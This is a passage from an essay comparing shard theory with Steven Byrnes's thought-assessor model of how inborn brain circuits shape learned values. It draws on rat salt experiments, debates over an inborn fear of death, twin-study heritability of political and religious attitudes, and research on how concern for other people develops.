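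Byrnes explains that result by suggesting that the cage itself made the rats expect salt. The steering subsystem, on his account, then gave positive valence to whatever they were thinking of doing, and pressing the lever was an obvious thing to do. His explanation is speculative, but it accounts for why rats approached the lever in one experiment and why they didn't plan in the other.

The more promising option is for shard theory to adopt something like thought assessors, which needn't conflict with information inaccessibility. *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (Turner, 2022) accepts that genes can build circuits that read the senses, because the nerves from the eye or the tongue arrive at predictable places. An assessor needs only a training signal from one of those places and a connection back to the steering subsystem. The genes don't have to specify where the concept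 of the lever will form, because the assessor finds it by learning.

Adopting assessors would still change shard theory considerably. On the day of the test, the attraction of the salt lever was a value in Pope and Turner's broad sense, but it wasn't a shard because it hadn't developed from past rewards. Prediction had linked the lever to salt, and an inborn circuit then made the lever attractive. Credit assignment didn't have to strengthen the thought of approaching it. With assessors, some desires would depend on what a concept predicts for the body, whether or not the concept had been active before a reward.

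Byrnes and shard theorists agree that concepts are learned, that basic drives are inborn, and that no gene can refer to the concept of a lever. They disagree about how much information the inborn part of the brain gets about a thought. Pope and Turner's reward circuits get none. In Byrnes's account, the inborn part can't read thoughts directly either, but it receives a running set of predictions about what they mean for the body. Experimenters could test this by silencing the proposed salt assessor just before salt-deficient rats first see the lever again. If Byrnes is right, the rats should lose their attraction to the lever even if they still know that salt comes next.

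How much this matters for people depends on how far ahead such predictions can reach. In Byrnes's original example, Dickinson ate watermelon on holiday, later drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning he set off to find more watermelon and felt nauseous only when he was close enough to see it. Byrnes took this to suggest that bodily predictions don't reach far. In a January 2026 update, he says that he oversimplified, because once Dickinson had tasted the watermelon again and gagged, even the distant thought of eating it would probably have made him nauseous. Byrnes now thinks that some bodily predictions reach further than his example suggested, at least in humans, perhaps because there are several assessors for nausea and one can train another. If so, inborn circuits could influence people's plans for next week as well as what they eat next.

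## Fear of death: whether genes can point to a learned concept

An inborn circuit can respond to salt because the tongue detects it. No sense organ detects death. Yet most people fear it, and it's natural to suppose that evolution wired the fear in. Turner argues in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* that it almost certainly didn't:

1. People learn the concept of death during life, as part of their world model.
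2. Nobody could predict, before the learning happens, which neurons will come to represent the concept.
3. Genes therefore can't specify a circuit that is active when a person thinks about death, inactive otherwise, and connected to fear.
4. If people fear death anyway, the fear must arise indirectly, from simpler inborn machinery combined with learning.

This is the argument for information inaccessibility. Turner infers from it that genes also can't build detectors for thoughts about one's family, cheating on a partner or someone else's higher status.

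He compares the genome to engineers who want an AI to value trees. They might plan to give it a goal that counts the trees in its world model. The trained network will probably have a concept of a tree, but before training the engineers don't know where it will form or what pattern of activity will represent it, so they can't write code that looks it up. They could at least study the network after training, whereas a person's genome is fixed at conception. Natural selection has had many generations to shape a detector, but a fixed detector can work only if the concept forms in the same place each time.

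Turner put the chance that genes can access several interesting mental events at 4 per cent, raised it to 8 after talking to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and then lowered it to 3, partly because of a 1950s dispute about instinct. Konrad Lorenz had treated a chick's pecking as inborn, and Daniel Lehrman replied that it could be traced to movements the embryo makes inside the egg. Lehrman's reply is a good reason to ask how a behaviour develops, but a weaker reason to lower the estimate. Every chick grows in an egg, so pecking that depends on those movements will appear about as reliably as pecking that doesn't.

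### Whether children have to learn what death is

Young children don't seem to have the adult concept of death. Speece and Brent (1984) reviewed the research and concluded that most children come to understand between the ages of five and seven that death is permanent, ends all the body's functions, and happens to everyone. In the online discussion of Turner's essay, one defender says that adults often have to explain to children that a dead person isn't asleep or far away.

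Children understand part of the concept earlier. Barrett and Behne (2005) asked children in Germany and Shuar children in Ecuador about sleeping and dead animals and people. By age four, children in both groups understood that a dead animal or person can't act but a sleeping one still could. The two groups reached this understanding at the same ages despite living very different lives, and Barrett and Behne suggest that humans have an evolved mechanism for telling the living from the dead. But the children could also have learned the difference by age four, since children everywhere come across dead insects.

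Elizabeth Spelke and other researchers on "core knowledge" argue that infants start with a few inborn systems for representing objects, agents, number and space. Izard, Spelke and colleagues (2009) found that newborns who heard sequences of 4 or 12 syllables looked longer at pictures with the matching number of shapes. If the core-knowledge view is right, a child might build the concept of death partly from an inborn idea of an agent. This weakens Turner's first premise but doesn't overturn it, because an early idea of agents doesn't include the knowledge that they all die or determine where the brain will store that knowledge.

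### Whether a concept forms in a predictable place

On a coarse scale, a learned concept often ends up in a similar place in different people's brains. Huth and colleagues (2016) scanned seven people while they listened to hours of stories and mapped which parts of the cortex responded to which kinds of word. The maps were similar from person to person, with each kind of word, such as those about people, places or numbers, activating roughly the same areas.

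Turner considers whether genes use this regularity by wiring a circuit to the place where the concept of a person usually forms. He rejects the idea because people blind from birth care about others as much as anyone does, yet their brains are organised so differently that such a circuit would miss their concept of a person. Blindness does change the cortex a great deal, and areas that normally handle vision can take on language instead. But Bedny, Pascual-Leone and Saxe (2009) found that adults blind from birth used the same regions as sighted adults when they thought about other people's beliefs. The location seems to be the same in blind people, at least for thoughts about other minds, so blindness is weaker evidence against the idea than Turner believes.

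The better argument is that genes may be unable to target the concept of death precisely enough. Byrnes accepts that most people may store it in the same part of the temporal lobe, perhaps even to the nearest millimetre. He doubts that it involves the same neurons, because people's conceptions of death differ and small children have none. A cubic millimetre of cortex contains tens of thousands of neurons, which presumably help represent many other things. A gene that connected the whole patch to fear would make people afraid of those things too.

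The size of the genome also limits what genes can specify. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each carrying two bits, for a total of 6 billion bits. An adult brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Even at one bit per synapse, a complete list of connections would take about 17,000 times as many bits as the genome holds. But this doesn't show that people learn everything else, because a short rule can generate a large, regular pattern.

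The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) calls this limit the genomic bottleneck, and he draws nearly the opposite lesson from it. Spiders can hunt as soon as they hatch and colts walk within hours of birth, so he thinks genomes must contain compact wiring rules that produce useful behaviour with little learning. Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues (2024) applied this idea by training a small artificial neural network to generate the connections of a much larger one, compressing the description of the larger network by several orders of magnitude. The large network could then perform its task before any training of its own, sometimes nearly as well as a fully trained network.

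So a small genome can carry more inborn ability than a count of synapses suggests. But this is only weak evidence that a concept of death could be inborn. A network that classifies images always receives the same kind of input at the same connections, whereas children may learn about death from a dead bird, a story or a grandparent's funeral, in any order.

### No fixed address, but perhaps another way in

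Turner's third premise goes further than the second. Even if nobody can predict where a concept will form, genes might specify a way to find it.

One critic in the discussion proposes that genes could describe a concept by examples. If the genome somehow stored a few crude pictures of trees, the developing brain could search for whichever neurons responded most strongly to all of them. The brain could similarly identify death as the thing that follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves others unable to act. The description wouldn't have to be exact, since even someone who believes in ghosts knows that a dead lion can't bite.

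Turner accepts that this is possible in principle, but he thinks such schemes usually fail when people try to make them work. He also points out that illness and the loss of power are themselves abstract, so genes would have to point to those concepts first. This is a fair objection to the example of death, but it is weaker for concepts closer to the senses. In Byrnes's account of the salt experiment, the thought assessors need only a bodily signal to learn from.

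Another critic argues that evolution built circuits for regulating the body long before the cortex existed. The cortex learns partly by predicting the signals from these circuits, so its concepts become tied to the circuits as they form. The critic says that merely thinking about a dangerous-looking man with a weapon sets off the old fear responses. Turner agreed that his essay should have discussed this, but asked how anyone knows that genes gain access to abstract concepts in this way.

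Phelps and colleagues (2001) told volunteers that they might get an electric shock when a square of a certain colour appeared. No shock came, yet the square made the volunteers sweat slightly and activated the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear. The volunteers had learned about the danger only from words, so a learned idea can trigger an inborn response even if that idea has never been paired with pain. The experiment doesn't show how the connection formed, and the volunteers had all felt pain before.

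Much of this dispute depends on what "directly" means. Ngo complained that one person might see direct specification where another sees a roundabout method, and he found it hard to tell whether he disagreed with Turner at all. Turner gives the example of cells that detect edges, which develop in nearly everyone's visual cortex. He wouldn't say that genes specify these cells directly, because the cells form through learning from what the eyes see. By that standard, genes could produce a fear of death in almost everybody without specifying it directly.

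The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby have long stressed that development can depend on anything the environment reliably supplies. Lungs need oxygen to grow properly, but they don't learn their structure from the air. If every child will eventually see something die, genes that produce a fear of death only after that experience will work nearly as well as genes that produce the fear without it. Turner's argument makes it very unlikely that genes specify a fixed connection to the concept of death, but it doesn't show that they have little influence on whether people fear death.

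### How the fear could arise without a detector

The simplest indirect explanation is that people fear death because it would prevent them from having everything else they want. The defender of Turner's argument compares this with having an arm turned into a balloon animal. Evolution can't have prepared people for that, but anyone would hate the idea because they can work out what losing the arm would mean. On this view, a child who learns that death is permanent needs no extra mechanism to dislike it.

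Inborn alarms can also protect people from particular causes of death. Feinstein and colleagues (2013) studied three patients with damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain. One of them had previously shown almost no fear of snakes, horror films or threats to her life. All three panicked when they breathed air with a high concentration of carbon dioxide, which builds up in the blood during suffocation. The body can detect carbon dioxide chemically, so this alarm can work without a concept of suffocation or death.

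Some fears are learned, but with an inborn bias. Cook and Mineka (1989) had laboratory-raised monkeys watch edited videos in which another monkey seemed terrified of either a toy snake or a flower. The viewers became afraid of snakes, but not of flowers. Genes can influence such a fear through a snake's shape, which the eyes detect.

Together, these explanations could fully explain adults' fear of death, but nobody has measured how much of it they account for. If this fear were only a judgement about what one stands to lose, people with little left to enjoy should fear death much less.

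### Miller's objection

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in *The heritability of human values* (2022) that findings from behaviour genetics contradict shard theory. Behaviour geneticists study how far genetic differences between people account for differences in how they think and act. Miller cites evidence that political views, religiosity, moral attitudes and food preferences are all heritable to some degree. He concludes that shard theory is too close to a blank-slate view of the mind.

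Miller also objects to the reasoning behind information inaccessibility. Genes build spines, hearts and retinas without first scanning an adult body for where they go. He says no complex organ could have evolved if genes had to locate a finished structure before influencing it. No one understands the step-by-step path from genes to a finger, so he thinks failing to imagine the path from genes to a fear of death proves nothing.

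The comparison with organs doesn't address part of Turner's point. A spine develops in a predictable position, and the nerves that serve it can follow chemical signals. A circuit for the fear of death would have to connect an inborn part of the brain to a learned concept, whose location varies from person to person. But Miller is right that not knowing how such a circuit could develop is a poor reason to rule it out. Turner's point also doesn't address the evidence on heritability.

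### How twin studies measure heritability

*Parental resources and heritability as factors shaping children's health* defines heritability as the share of the differences among individuals that genetic differences cause. It applies to a particular population and can vary with age, sex and country. Heritability is a poor guide to whether genes build a trait. Genes build human hands, but most people who have only one hand lost the other in an accident, so the heritability of the number of hands is low. Similarly, a fear of death that genes wired identically into everyone would have a heritability close to zero.

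Researchers usually estimate heritability by comparing twins. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Suppose the differences in a trait come from genes (A), from surroundings that twins share (C) and from everything else (E), with A + C + E = 1. If both kinds of twin share their surroundings to the same extent, the correlations between twins should be

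identical twins: A + C

fraternal twins: A/2 + C

The difference between these is A/2, so doubling it gives the heritability.

Fearon, Shmueli-Goetz and colleagues (2013), in *Genetic and environmental influences on adolescent attachment*, interviewed 551 pairs of 15-year-old twins to assess attachment, roughly how secure they were in their relationships with their parents. The correlation was 0.42 for identical twins and 0.20 for fraternal twins, so

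A = 2 × (0.42 − 0.20) = 0.44

This leaves −0.02 for the twins' shared surroundings. A negative share is impossible, so those surroundings probably made little or no difference. The remaining 0.58 comes from experiences that only one twin had and from measurement error. The heritability estimate is sensitive to small changes in the correlations. If the fraternal correlation had been 0.25, for example, the heritability would have been 0.34. According to Fearon and colleagues, earlier studies had consistently found only limited genetic influence on attachment in infancy.

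The same method gives similar figures for religion and politics, which are closer than attachment to what people usually mean by values. Koenig, McGue and colleagues (2005) studied 273 pairs of adult male twins. The correlation for how religious they were was 0.62 for identical twins and 0.42 for fraternal twins, which gives a heritability of 0.40. A fuller statistical model gave 0.44, but only 0.12 for how religious the men remembered being as adolescents.

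*Genes, Culture and Conservatism* collects results from questionnaires on conservatism, including one from the Virginia 30,000 study of twins and their relatives and another from a Minnesota study of twins who grew up apart. *The winding roads to adulthood* reports on a wide range of traits in young adults.

| Measure | Heritability | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conservatism, men in Virginia | 0.65 | *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* |
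| Conservatism, women in Virginia | 0.45 | *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* |
| Conservatism, twins raised apart | 0.56 | *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* |
| Religiousness, adult men | 0.44 | Koenig and colleagues |
| Concern for the environment, young adults | 0.53 | *The winding roads to adulthood* |
| General risk-taking, young adults | 0.50 | *The winding roads to adulthood* |
| Media use, young adults | 0.51 | *The winding roads to adulthood* |

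Some traits are less heritable. The average heritability across all the traits in *The winding roads to adulthood* was 0.34. Dawes and Weinschenk (2020), in *On the genetic basis of political orientation*, put the heritability of political ideology at about 0.4. Hatemi, Medland and colleagues (2014), in *Genetic influences on political ideologies*, combined data on over 12,000 pairs of twins from nine studies in five democracies. They found genetic influence however the studies had measured ideology, except when a question used the words "Left–Right".

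If parents treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, doubling the difference gives too high an estimate, though the result for twins raised apart makes it unlikely that this explains everything. People also tend to marry those who share their politics. Fraternal twins born to such couples share more than half of the relevant genes, which makes the estimate too low. *Missing compared to what?* describes an early study that added the attitudes of husbands and wives to those of twins. Kandler, Instinske and Bell (2025), in *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, included 2,016 parents and 435 other siblings of German twins, which lets researchers test more of these assumptions.

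Fuentes and Bird (2022), in *Heritability is a poor, if not unhelpful, measure*, argue that heritability is only a correlation and doesn't show how much genetic differences contribute to a trait. They think human culture makes it especially misleading. A twin study within one country can't detect an influence that affects everyone there equally, such as a state religion. A reader of Miller's essay told him that heritability couldn't support the claims he wanted to make. The reader had no better measure to offer when Miller asked, but said he too believed that human values are largely genetic.

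### How genes could change values without naming them

Miller's criticism surprised Pope, who rejects the blank slate. He thinks shard theory is about how genes influence values and doesn't predict any particular level of heritability, though it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism.

Playing basketball is probably quite heritable, because height is, but no gene contains a concept of basketball. Genes could affect values similarly, by making a reward circuit more sensitive, making a person more curious or changing how fast part of the cortex learns. Suppose an inherited sensitivity to threat accounts for 40 per cent of the differences in some political attitude, and experiences that twins don't share account for the rest. The attitude will then have a correlation of 0.4 between identical twins and 0.2 between fraternal twins. A gene that somehow referred to the attitude itself would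 produce the same correlations.

The heritability of media use favours the indirect explanation. Young people's media use is about as heritable as their concern for the environment, yet those media hardly existed while the brain was evolving. If genes can have that much influence on something they can't refer to, a heritability of 0.5 for a political view is no evidence that genes refer to politics.

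Miller's best reply points to the fact that genetic influence on many traits, including religiousness, grows with age. Conservatism shows no sign of genetic influence before the age of about 20 and clear signs afterwards. Miller thinks shard theory implies the opposite, because if genes have most of their effect before birth, their influence should fade as experience accumulates.

Byrnes isn't surprised by this. He imagines a woman whose inborn rewards would make authoritarian ideas appeal to her, but who never hears such ideas during a sheltered childhood. She can become an authoritarian only when she meets people who argue for them. He adds that inborn rewards change with age, as the sex drive does at puberty.

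A small model shows how the genetic share could grow. Suppose each relevant experience moves an attitude by g/5 plus a random amount, where g is an inherited sensitivity, and g and the random amount each have a variance of 1. After n experiences, the inherited part has a variance of n²/25 and the random part has a variance of n. The inherited share is n/(n + 25), which is 4 per cent after one experience, 29 per cent after ten and 50 per cent after 25. It rises because the inherited influence always pushes the same way, while the random ones partly cancel out. This rise is gradual, so the abrupt change in conservatism needs a further explanation, such as young adults leaving home and choosing their own company.

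Miller also emphasises that growing up in the same family has little effect on many traits. This is less of a problem for shard theory than it looks. *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics* explains that no trait is completely heritable, and that most environmental influence comes from experiences that twins in the same home don't share. These would include accidents of reward, such as which friends each twin made.

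Byrnes also gives a rough estimate of how much of the brain's motivation is inborn. He likes a certain brand of chocolate, the Charles River, his neighbour Dani and perhaps 5,000 other things, and nobody thinks there is a gene for each. He guesses that describing the inborn reward circuits would take thousands of lines of simplified computer code, while describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions. The learned part would then be roughly a thousand to a million times larger, though changing one line of the inborn code might still alter thousands of desires. Byrnes also objects to Pope and Turner calling the inborn circuits "crude", because thousands of lines allow for fairly intricate machinery.

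### Evidence that could separate the two views

Both views predict the twin correlations, so it would help to know how genes affect values. If genes act mainly through general sensitivities, measuring those sensitivities should account for most of the genetic influence on a political or moral view. The results so far are mixed. *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems*, a 2024 study by Kleppesto, Czajkowski and colleagues, found that both share genetics with trust and altruism, which suggests some common causes. But according to *Political Attitudes Develop Independently of Personality Traits*, even the larger correlations between political attitudes and the five standard personality traits are typically only 0.2 to 0.3. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9 per cent of the variation. Personality questionnaires may be a poor measure of reward circuits, but anyone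 who thinks genes work through such circuits still has to explain the rest of the genetic influence.

One critic of Turner's essay suggested looking for a gene whose only effect is to change how people think about something abstract, such as seeking power. Finding one would show that genes can influence single concepts, even if only indirectly. Proving that the gene did nothing else would be hard, and such genes may not exist. *Genetic influences on political ideologies* predicts that thousands of genetic markers influence ideology, each with a very small effect, which would be consistent with genes being able to influence single concepts or not.

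Researchers could study the fear of death by following children from before they understand death until well afterwards. If inborn machinery attaches fear to the concept, the fear should appear soon after the concept does, even in children who haven't yet thought about what they would lose by dying. If the fear comes from working out what they would lose, it should grow as they understand each loss. The researchers would also have to record what adults tell the children, because a frightened parent could make the fear appear just as soon, even if genes play no part.

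## Other people: from face detectors to caring about someone

Caring about a friend is harder to explain than a baby's desire to drink juice, because someone who cares about a friend also wants things for the friend, such as her recovery from an illness, even when the two are far apart. If genes can't refer to the concept of a friend, this concern has to develop from signals that inborn circuits can detect.

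### A reward for smiles

Pope and Turner suggest that one such signal comes from a smile detector below the cortex. Suppose a girl finds a toddler crying over a lost toy. She thinks about cheering him up and finds the toy, and he smiles. The detector triggers a reward, which strengthens thoughts like "he's upset" and "I could make him happy". More rewards follow when she catches him as he trips on a step or lets him win a game. The thoughts that recur contain the concept of a child being happy or safe, and in time this concept influences her decisions in its own right.

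Nobody has identified such a detector, though some findings are encouraging. Farroni and colleagues (2007) found that newborns looked longer at a happy face than at a fearful one, but the babies may already have seen many smiling adults, so the preference could be learned. Strathearn and colleagues (2008) scanned 28 first-time mothers looking at photographs of babies. Regions associated with dopamine responded when a mother saw her own baby smiling, but not when the baby looked sad. They responded less to an unfamiliar baby's smile, so if a crude detector is involved, learning has added a good deal to it.

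People blind from birth come to care about others too, though they have never seen a smile. To explain this, Pope and Turner would need to propose other detectors, perhaps for laughter or a gentle touch. This is plausible, but it means the smile can only be one example of the signals involved.

### What a chick learns to follow

Newly hatched chicks and goslings soon start following the first suitable moving object they see, normally their mother. This behavior, called filial imprinting, shows more clearly than anything in humans how a rough inborn preference can lead to an attachment to one individual.

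Gabriel Horn and his colleagues at Cambridge kept newly hatched chicks in the dark, then showed them either a rotating red box or a stuffed jungle fowl, the wild ancestor of the chicken. When the chicks could later choose between the two, they tended to approach the one they had seen before. But learning didn't entirely explain this preference. Johnson, Bolhuis and Horn (1985) found that chicks that had seen neither object, but had spent some time in a running wheel, came to prefer the fowl within about a day.

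The inborn preference is crude. Johnson and Horn (1988) found that it depends on the head and neck, and that chicks liked a stuffed duck or even a polecat as much as a jungle fowl. Learning then narrows the preference to an individual. Damage to a small part of the forebrain abolished chicks' learned preference for a red box, but chicks trained with a fowl still preferred the fowl. Chicks with this damage could no longer tell a fowl they knew from another.

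So one system makes the chick attend to roughly the right kind of thing, and another learns what that thing looks like. Byrnes describes how this could work in *Symbol Grounding and Human Social Instincts*, part of his series on brain-like AI. A simple image processor in the midbrain detects something vaguely like a mother. During a critical period, which he puts at 13 to 16 hours after hatching, its signal trains a thought assessor to recognise whatever the chick is looking at. Training then stops permanently, and the assessor's output signals to the inborn circuits when mother is near. Genes can therefore attach a reward to a particular mother without containing a description of her.

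Byrnes says he hasn't read the imprinting literature deeply. The critical period is less strict than in his model. Chicks kept in the dark remain able to imprint for longer, and some chicks later transfer their preference to a second object. But the broad arrangement fits Horn's results well.

Imprinting also fits part of Pope and Turner's proposal. Bateson and Reese (1969) found that day-old chicks and ducklings would learn to step on a pedal that turned on a flashing light, so the sight of a suitable object can act as a reward before the bird is attached to anything. A chick that follows its mother wants to be near her, but nothing in these experiments suggests that it wants her to be well, and a chick can follow a box, which has no wellbeing. Imprinting can explain how an individual becomes important to an animal, but not how the animal comes to want things for that individual's sake.

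### Newborn babies and monkeys that had never seen a face

Goren, Sarty and Wu (1975) tested 40 babies with a median age of nine minutes. An experimenter slowly moved a paddle-shaped drawing in front of each baby. The babies turned further to follow a simple face than a scrambled face or a blank. Johnson and colleagues (1991) repeated the result with babies in their first hour of life. They also found that babies' tendency to track such patterns declined in the second month.

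John Morton and Mark Johnson explained this with a theory based on research on chicks. An inborn mechanism, probably below the cortex, directs newborns towards anything arranged roughly like a face. This gives the cortex plenty of faces to learn from, and the learned system then takes over. The inborn mechanism may not be specific to faces. Macchi Cassia, Turati and Simion (2004) found that newborns prefer patterns with more elements in the upper half, and that they liked a scrambled face arranged this way as much as a real one.

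Raising monkeys without faces is a stronger test of what experience adds. Yoichi Sugita (2008) kept infant Japanese macaques from seeing any faces for 6 to 24 months, and their human carers wore masks. When the monkeys were shown photographs, they looked at faces more than at objects and could tell individual faces apart, both human and monkey. After a month of seeing either human faces or monkey faces, they were good at distinguishing faces of the kind they had seen but had trouble with the other kind.

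Arcaro, Livingstone and colleagues (2017) got a different result with three macaques whose carers wore welding masks. Normally raised monkeys develop patches of cortex that respond mainly to faces, but these three didn't, although other parts of their visual cortex developed normally. They also didn't prefer to look at faces. They looked instead at hands, which brought them food, and their cortex responded strongly to hands. Arcaro and colleagues suggest that monkeys look at whatever matters in their lives, and that looking shapes the cortex.

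The two studies differ on whether monkeys prefer faces without experience of them, and the samples are too small to easily tell why. But both show that what a monkey sees early on strongly affects what it later recognises, which supports Pope and Turner's view that the relevant concepts are learned. Arcaro's study is especially relevant to shard theory, because reward may have determined what the monkeys paid attention to and therefore what they learned.

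All this evidence is about attention, but the smile proposal requires a detector that triggers reward. A baby could have an inborn tendency to look at faces without finding them rewarding, as Pope assumes. That tendency would still help his theory, because babies who look at people from the first hour will have detailed concepts of particular people by the time rewards for smiles start to build up.

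### The child in the pond

If shards act most strongly in contexts like those that formed them, the smile proposal predicts that people will care most about someone whose face and distress they can see, because helping brought a smile in those conditions.

Pope and Turner apply this to an example by the philosopher Peter Singer. Almost anyone would ruin their clothes to save a child drowning in a shallow pond, yet few people give the price of those clothes to save a child in a distant country. Singer argued in 1972 that distance makes no moral difference. Pope and Turner explain the behaviour, without defending it, by saying that a child struggling in the water resembles the children whose smiles formed the shard, whereas a request from a charity doesn't.

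Pope and Turner explain insensitivity to numbers in much the same way. In a survey by Desvousges and colleagues, people said what they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. They argue that past rewards came from helping one individual or a few at a time, which strengthened responses to the thought of someone in trouble, and that this thought is much the same whether the problem affects thousands or millions.

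The pond and the charity differ in many ways besides distance. At the pond you are the only person who can help, you can see what is wrong, and wading in will almost certainly work. Nagel and Waldmann (2013) ran five experiments that separated physical distance from such factors, and found that distance by itself did not affect how strongly people thought someone was obliged to help. Shard theorists could accept this, since a shard's activation depends on which thoughts and sensations are active, not on the number of miles. But the participants judged obligations in written stories, where nobody is in plain view, so the experiments can't show how people would react at a real pond.

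### One child with a name

Studies of the identified-victim effect test the prediction more directly, because a name and a photograph should make a distant child seem more like children people have met. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) paid people five dollars to fill out a survey and then asked them to donate some of it to Save the Children. In one of the experiments, people who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, and saw her picture gave an average of $2.38. People who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14, and those who got both gave $1.43.

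This is what Pope and Turner would expect, but later research suggests that the effect is small at best. A meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley (2016) found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, which accounts for 0.25% of the variation. The effect was larger for a single poor child shown in a photograph, which is roughly the case where shard theory would predict it. Maier and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the same studies and found signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. They also repeated the Rokia experiments with about 1,000 people and found no difference between responses to Rokia and responses to the statistics. Majumder and colleagues failed to replicate a 2005 experiment by Kogut and Ritov in which people had offered more for one identified child than for a group.

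The replication isn't exact, because Maier and colleagues asked about imaginary donations, whereas the original participants gave real money. Maier and colleagues suggest that people are simply insensitive to the number of victims. This is consistent with Pope and Turner's view of numbers but removes much of their support for the claim about context.

An earlier experiment by Small and Loewenstein (2003) would be hard to explain with the smile proposal even if the effect turned out to be real. Every participant got ten dollars, and then half of them, chosen at random, lost it. Those who kept their money could give some to a person who had lost theirs, whom they knew only by a number. They gave more if they had already drawn the number than if they were about to draw it. They had no face or story to make the victim seem more like anyone they had helped before, so resemblance to past rewards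 can't easily explain the difference.

### Producing smiles or wanting someone to be well

Byrnes objects that a reward for smiles might teach people to produce smiles instead of caring about anyone's welfare. Making a toddler happy usually makes him smile, so thoughts of both will tend to be active before the reward. But a child's smiles and his welfare don't always go together. A vaccination protects him but makes him cry, while a third ice cream gets a smile without doing him any good. Across such cases, the thought of a smile predicts the reward better than the thought of the child's welfare does. As in the juice example, strengthening whichever thoughts were active doesn't favour the thought of his welfare over the thought of his smile.

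The problem is worse when the friend is absent. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that desires last only if they track a real pattern in the rewards. A smile detector can't respond to a smile the person doesn't see. The person might at first be pleased to think of a faraway friend being happy, because the thought resembles seeing her happy. But no reward would follow, and the person would learn to treat the two cases differently.

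The prediction rule from the juice example shows how fast this could happen. Suppose the thought "my friend is happy" has gained a value of 1 over many occasions when she was present. A second feature, "she isn't here", starts at 0 and is active only when she is away. The reward is 1 if she is happy and present, and 0 if she is happy but away. The learning rate is 0.3, and she is alternately away and present.

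| Rounds (one occasion away, one together) | Expected reward when she is happy and in sight | Expected reward when she is happy but away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.07 |

The learner still enjoys seeing her friend happy, but hardly cares how her friend is doing when they are apart. Most people aren't like this.

Pope and Turner can reply that they don't claim the brain learns by predicting reward. Under direct reinforcement, concern for an absent friend would survive going unrewarded, just as the baby would go on grabbing pouches of water. But any correction that lets her stop grabbing them will tend to weaken her concern for the friend too, unless something else rewards it. News of the friend might do so, or the friend's smile when they next meet. That may well be enough to sustain concern for a friend, but it wouldn't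 sustain concern for a stranger who never writes back.

Experiments with small children give some reason to doubt that smiles and praise are what teach people to help. Warneken and Tomasello (2008) let 20-month-olds help an adult who had dropped something. Some children got a toy each time they helped, some got praise, and some got nothing. Later, those who had received toys helped less than the others, while praise made no difference. The toys could have shifted the credit from helping to getting toys, as shard theorists might have predicted. But praise should have strengthened helping, unless the children were already helping so often that they could hardly help more.

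Two-year-olds also seem to care about more than their own part in helping. Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello (2012) measured the pupils of children watching an adult who needed help. Pupils widen with arousal, and the children's pupils shrank as much when someone else helped the adult as when the child did, but stayed wide when nobody helped. A child who mainly wanted to earn a smile should have been disappointed when someone else helped first. But these children had already had two years of rewards in the company of other people, so the experiment doesn't show where their concern came from.

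### Reading another person's feelings

Byrnes thinks that evolution solved the problem of the absent friend by letting thoughts produce reward. In his example, genes can build a circuit that detects a large spider in view, but not one that directly detects a spider behind the sofa. If only the visible spider produced an unpleasant signal, people would learn to feel better by closing their eyes. So before the reward is issued, something in the brain has to extend the signal from seeing a spider to believing that one is near. Byrnes thinks the thought assessors from his account of the salt experiment do this.

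*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) applies the idea to people. In outline, the proposed mechanism works like this:

1. Inborn circuits in the brainstem respond to rough signs of another person, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. They switch on a signal in the steering subsystem that means, in effect, "this is about a person".
2. Assessors learn to switch on the same signal when someone merely thinks about a person.
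3. The signal briefly turns attention away from the thinker's own bodily feelings. Any feelings that her world model represents at that moment are then likely to belong to the person she has in mind.
4. Another assessor has learned from her own life which representations go with pleasure and displeasure. It now responds to the other person's apparent feelings, and the steering subsystem can tell that they aren't her own because the signal from step 1 is on.
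5. If she regards the person as a friend, apparent pleasure produces a positive reward and apparent displeasure a negative one. If she regards the person as an enemy, the signs are reversed, which produces spite.

Byrnes stresses that the third step takes a fraction of a second and has little in common with deliberately imagining yourself in someone else's place. His example is a tyrannical boss called Zoe. One assessor learns from the sight of Zoe that meeting her is stressful for you, while another responds to whether Zoe herself seems stressed. The brain needs to keep these two responses separate, because otherwise you couldn't be nervous about a cheerful boss.

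The assessors could unlearn their responses just as the prediction rule does in the table, so Byrnes adds the restriction that they learn only when attention is on what is actually happening to the body or in front of the eyes. During memories and daydreams they still produce output but don't update, so thinking about an absent friend doesn't weaken their response to her. If the assessors turned each thought of her happiness into a reward of, for example, 0.5, the value in the right-hand column would settle at 0.5 instead of falling to 0.

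Byrnes also includes how important the other person seems, which he links to a brief burst of arousal. In simplified form, the reward is

reward = friendship × importance × apparent pleasure

where friendship runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend, and apparent pleasure is negative for someone who is suffering. Suppose your boss and your neighbour both have a friendship value of 0.5, but their importance is 1 and 0.2. If each seems miserable (−1), the rewards are −0.5 for the boss and −0.1 for the neighbour. An equally important enemy's misery would give +0.5.

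The same circuit may explain why people want others to like them. It is especially active when someone makes eye contact with you or says hello, and at those moments they are usually thinking about you. The circuit therefore rewards you when other people feel pleasure, and especially when they are pleased with you. Byrnes calls the general kind Sympathy Reward and the second kind Approval Reward. He thinks both contribute to people's moral principles.

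### How far Byrnes's account solves the problem

Rewarding apparent feelings is an improvement on rewarding smiles, because the reward no longer depends on what a face is doing, but it still doesn't track welfare. Byrnes acknowledges that Sympathy Reward alone would favour slipping an unhappy friend a drug that made her cheerful, or putting her in an experience machine against her will. He thinks Approval Reward usually prevents this, since people imagine how she would feel about them if she knew. The parent at the vaccination clinic also needs something beyond sympathy, such as the thought of how the child would feel if he were ill.

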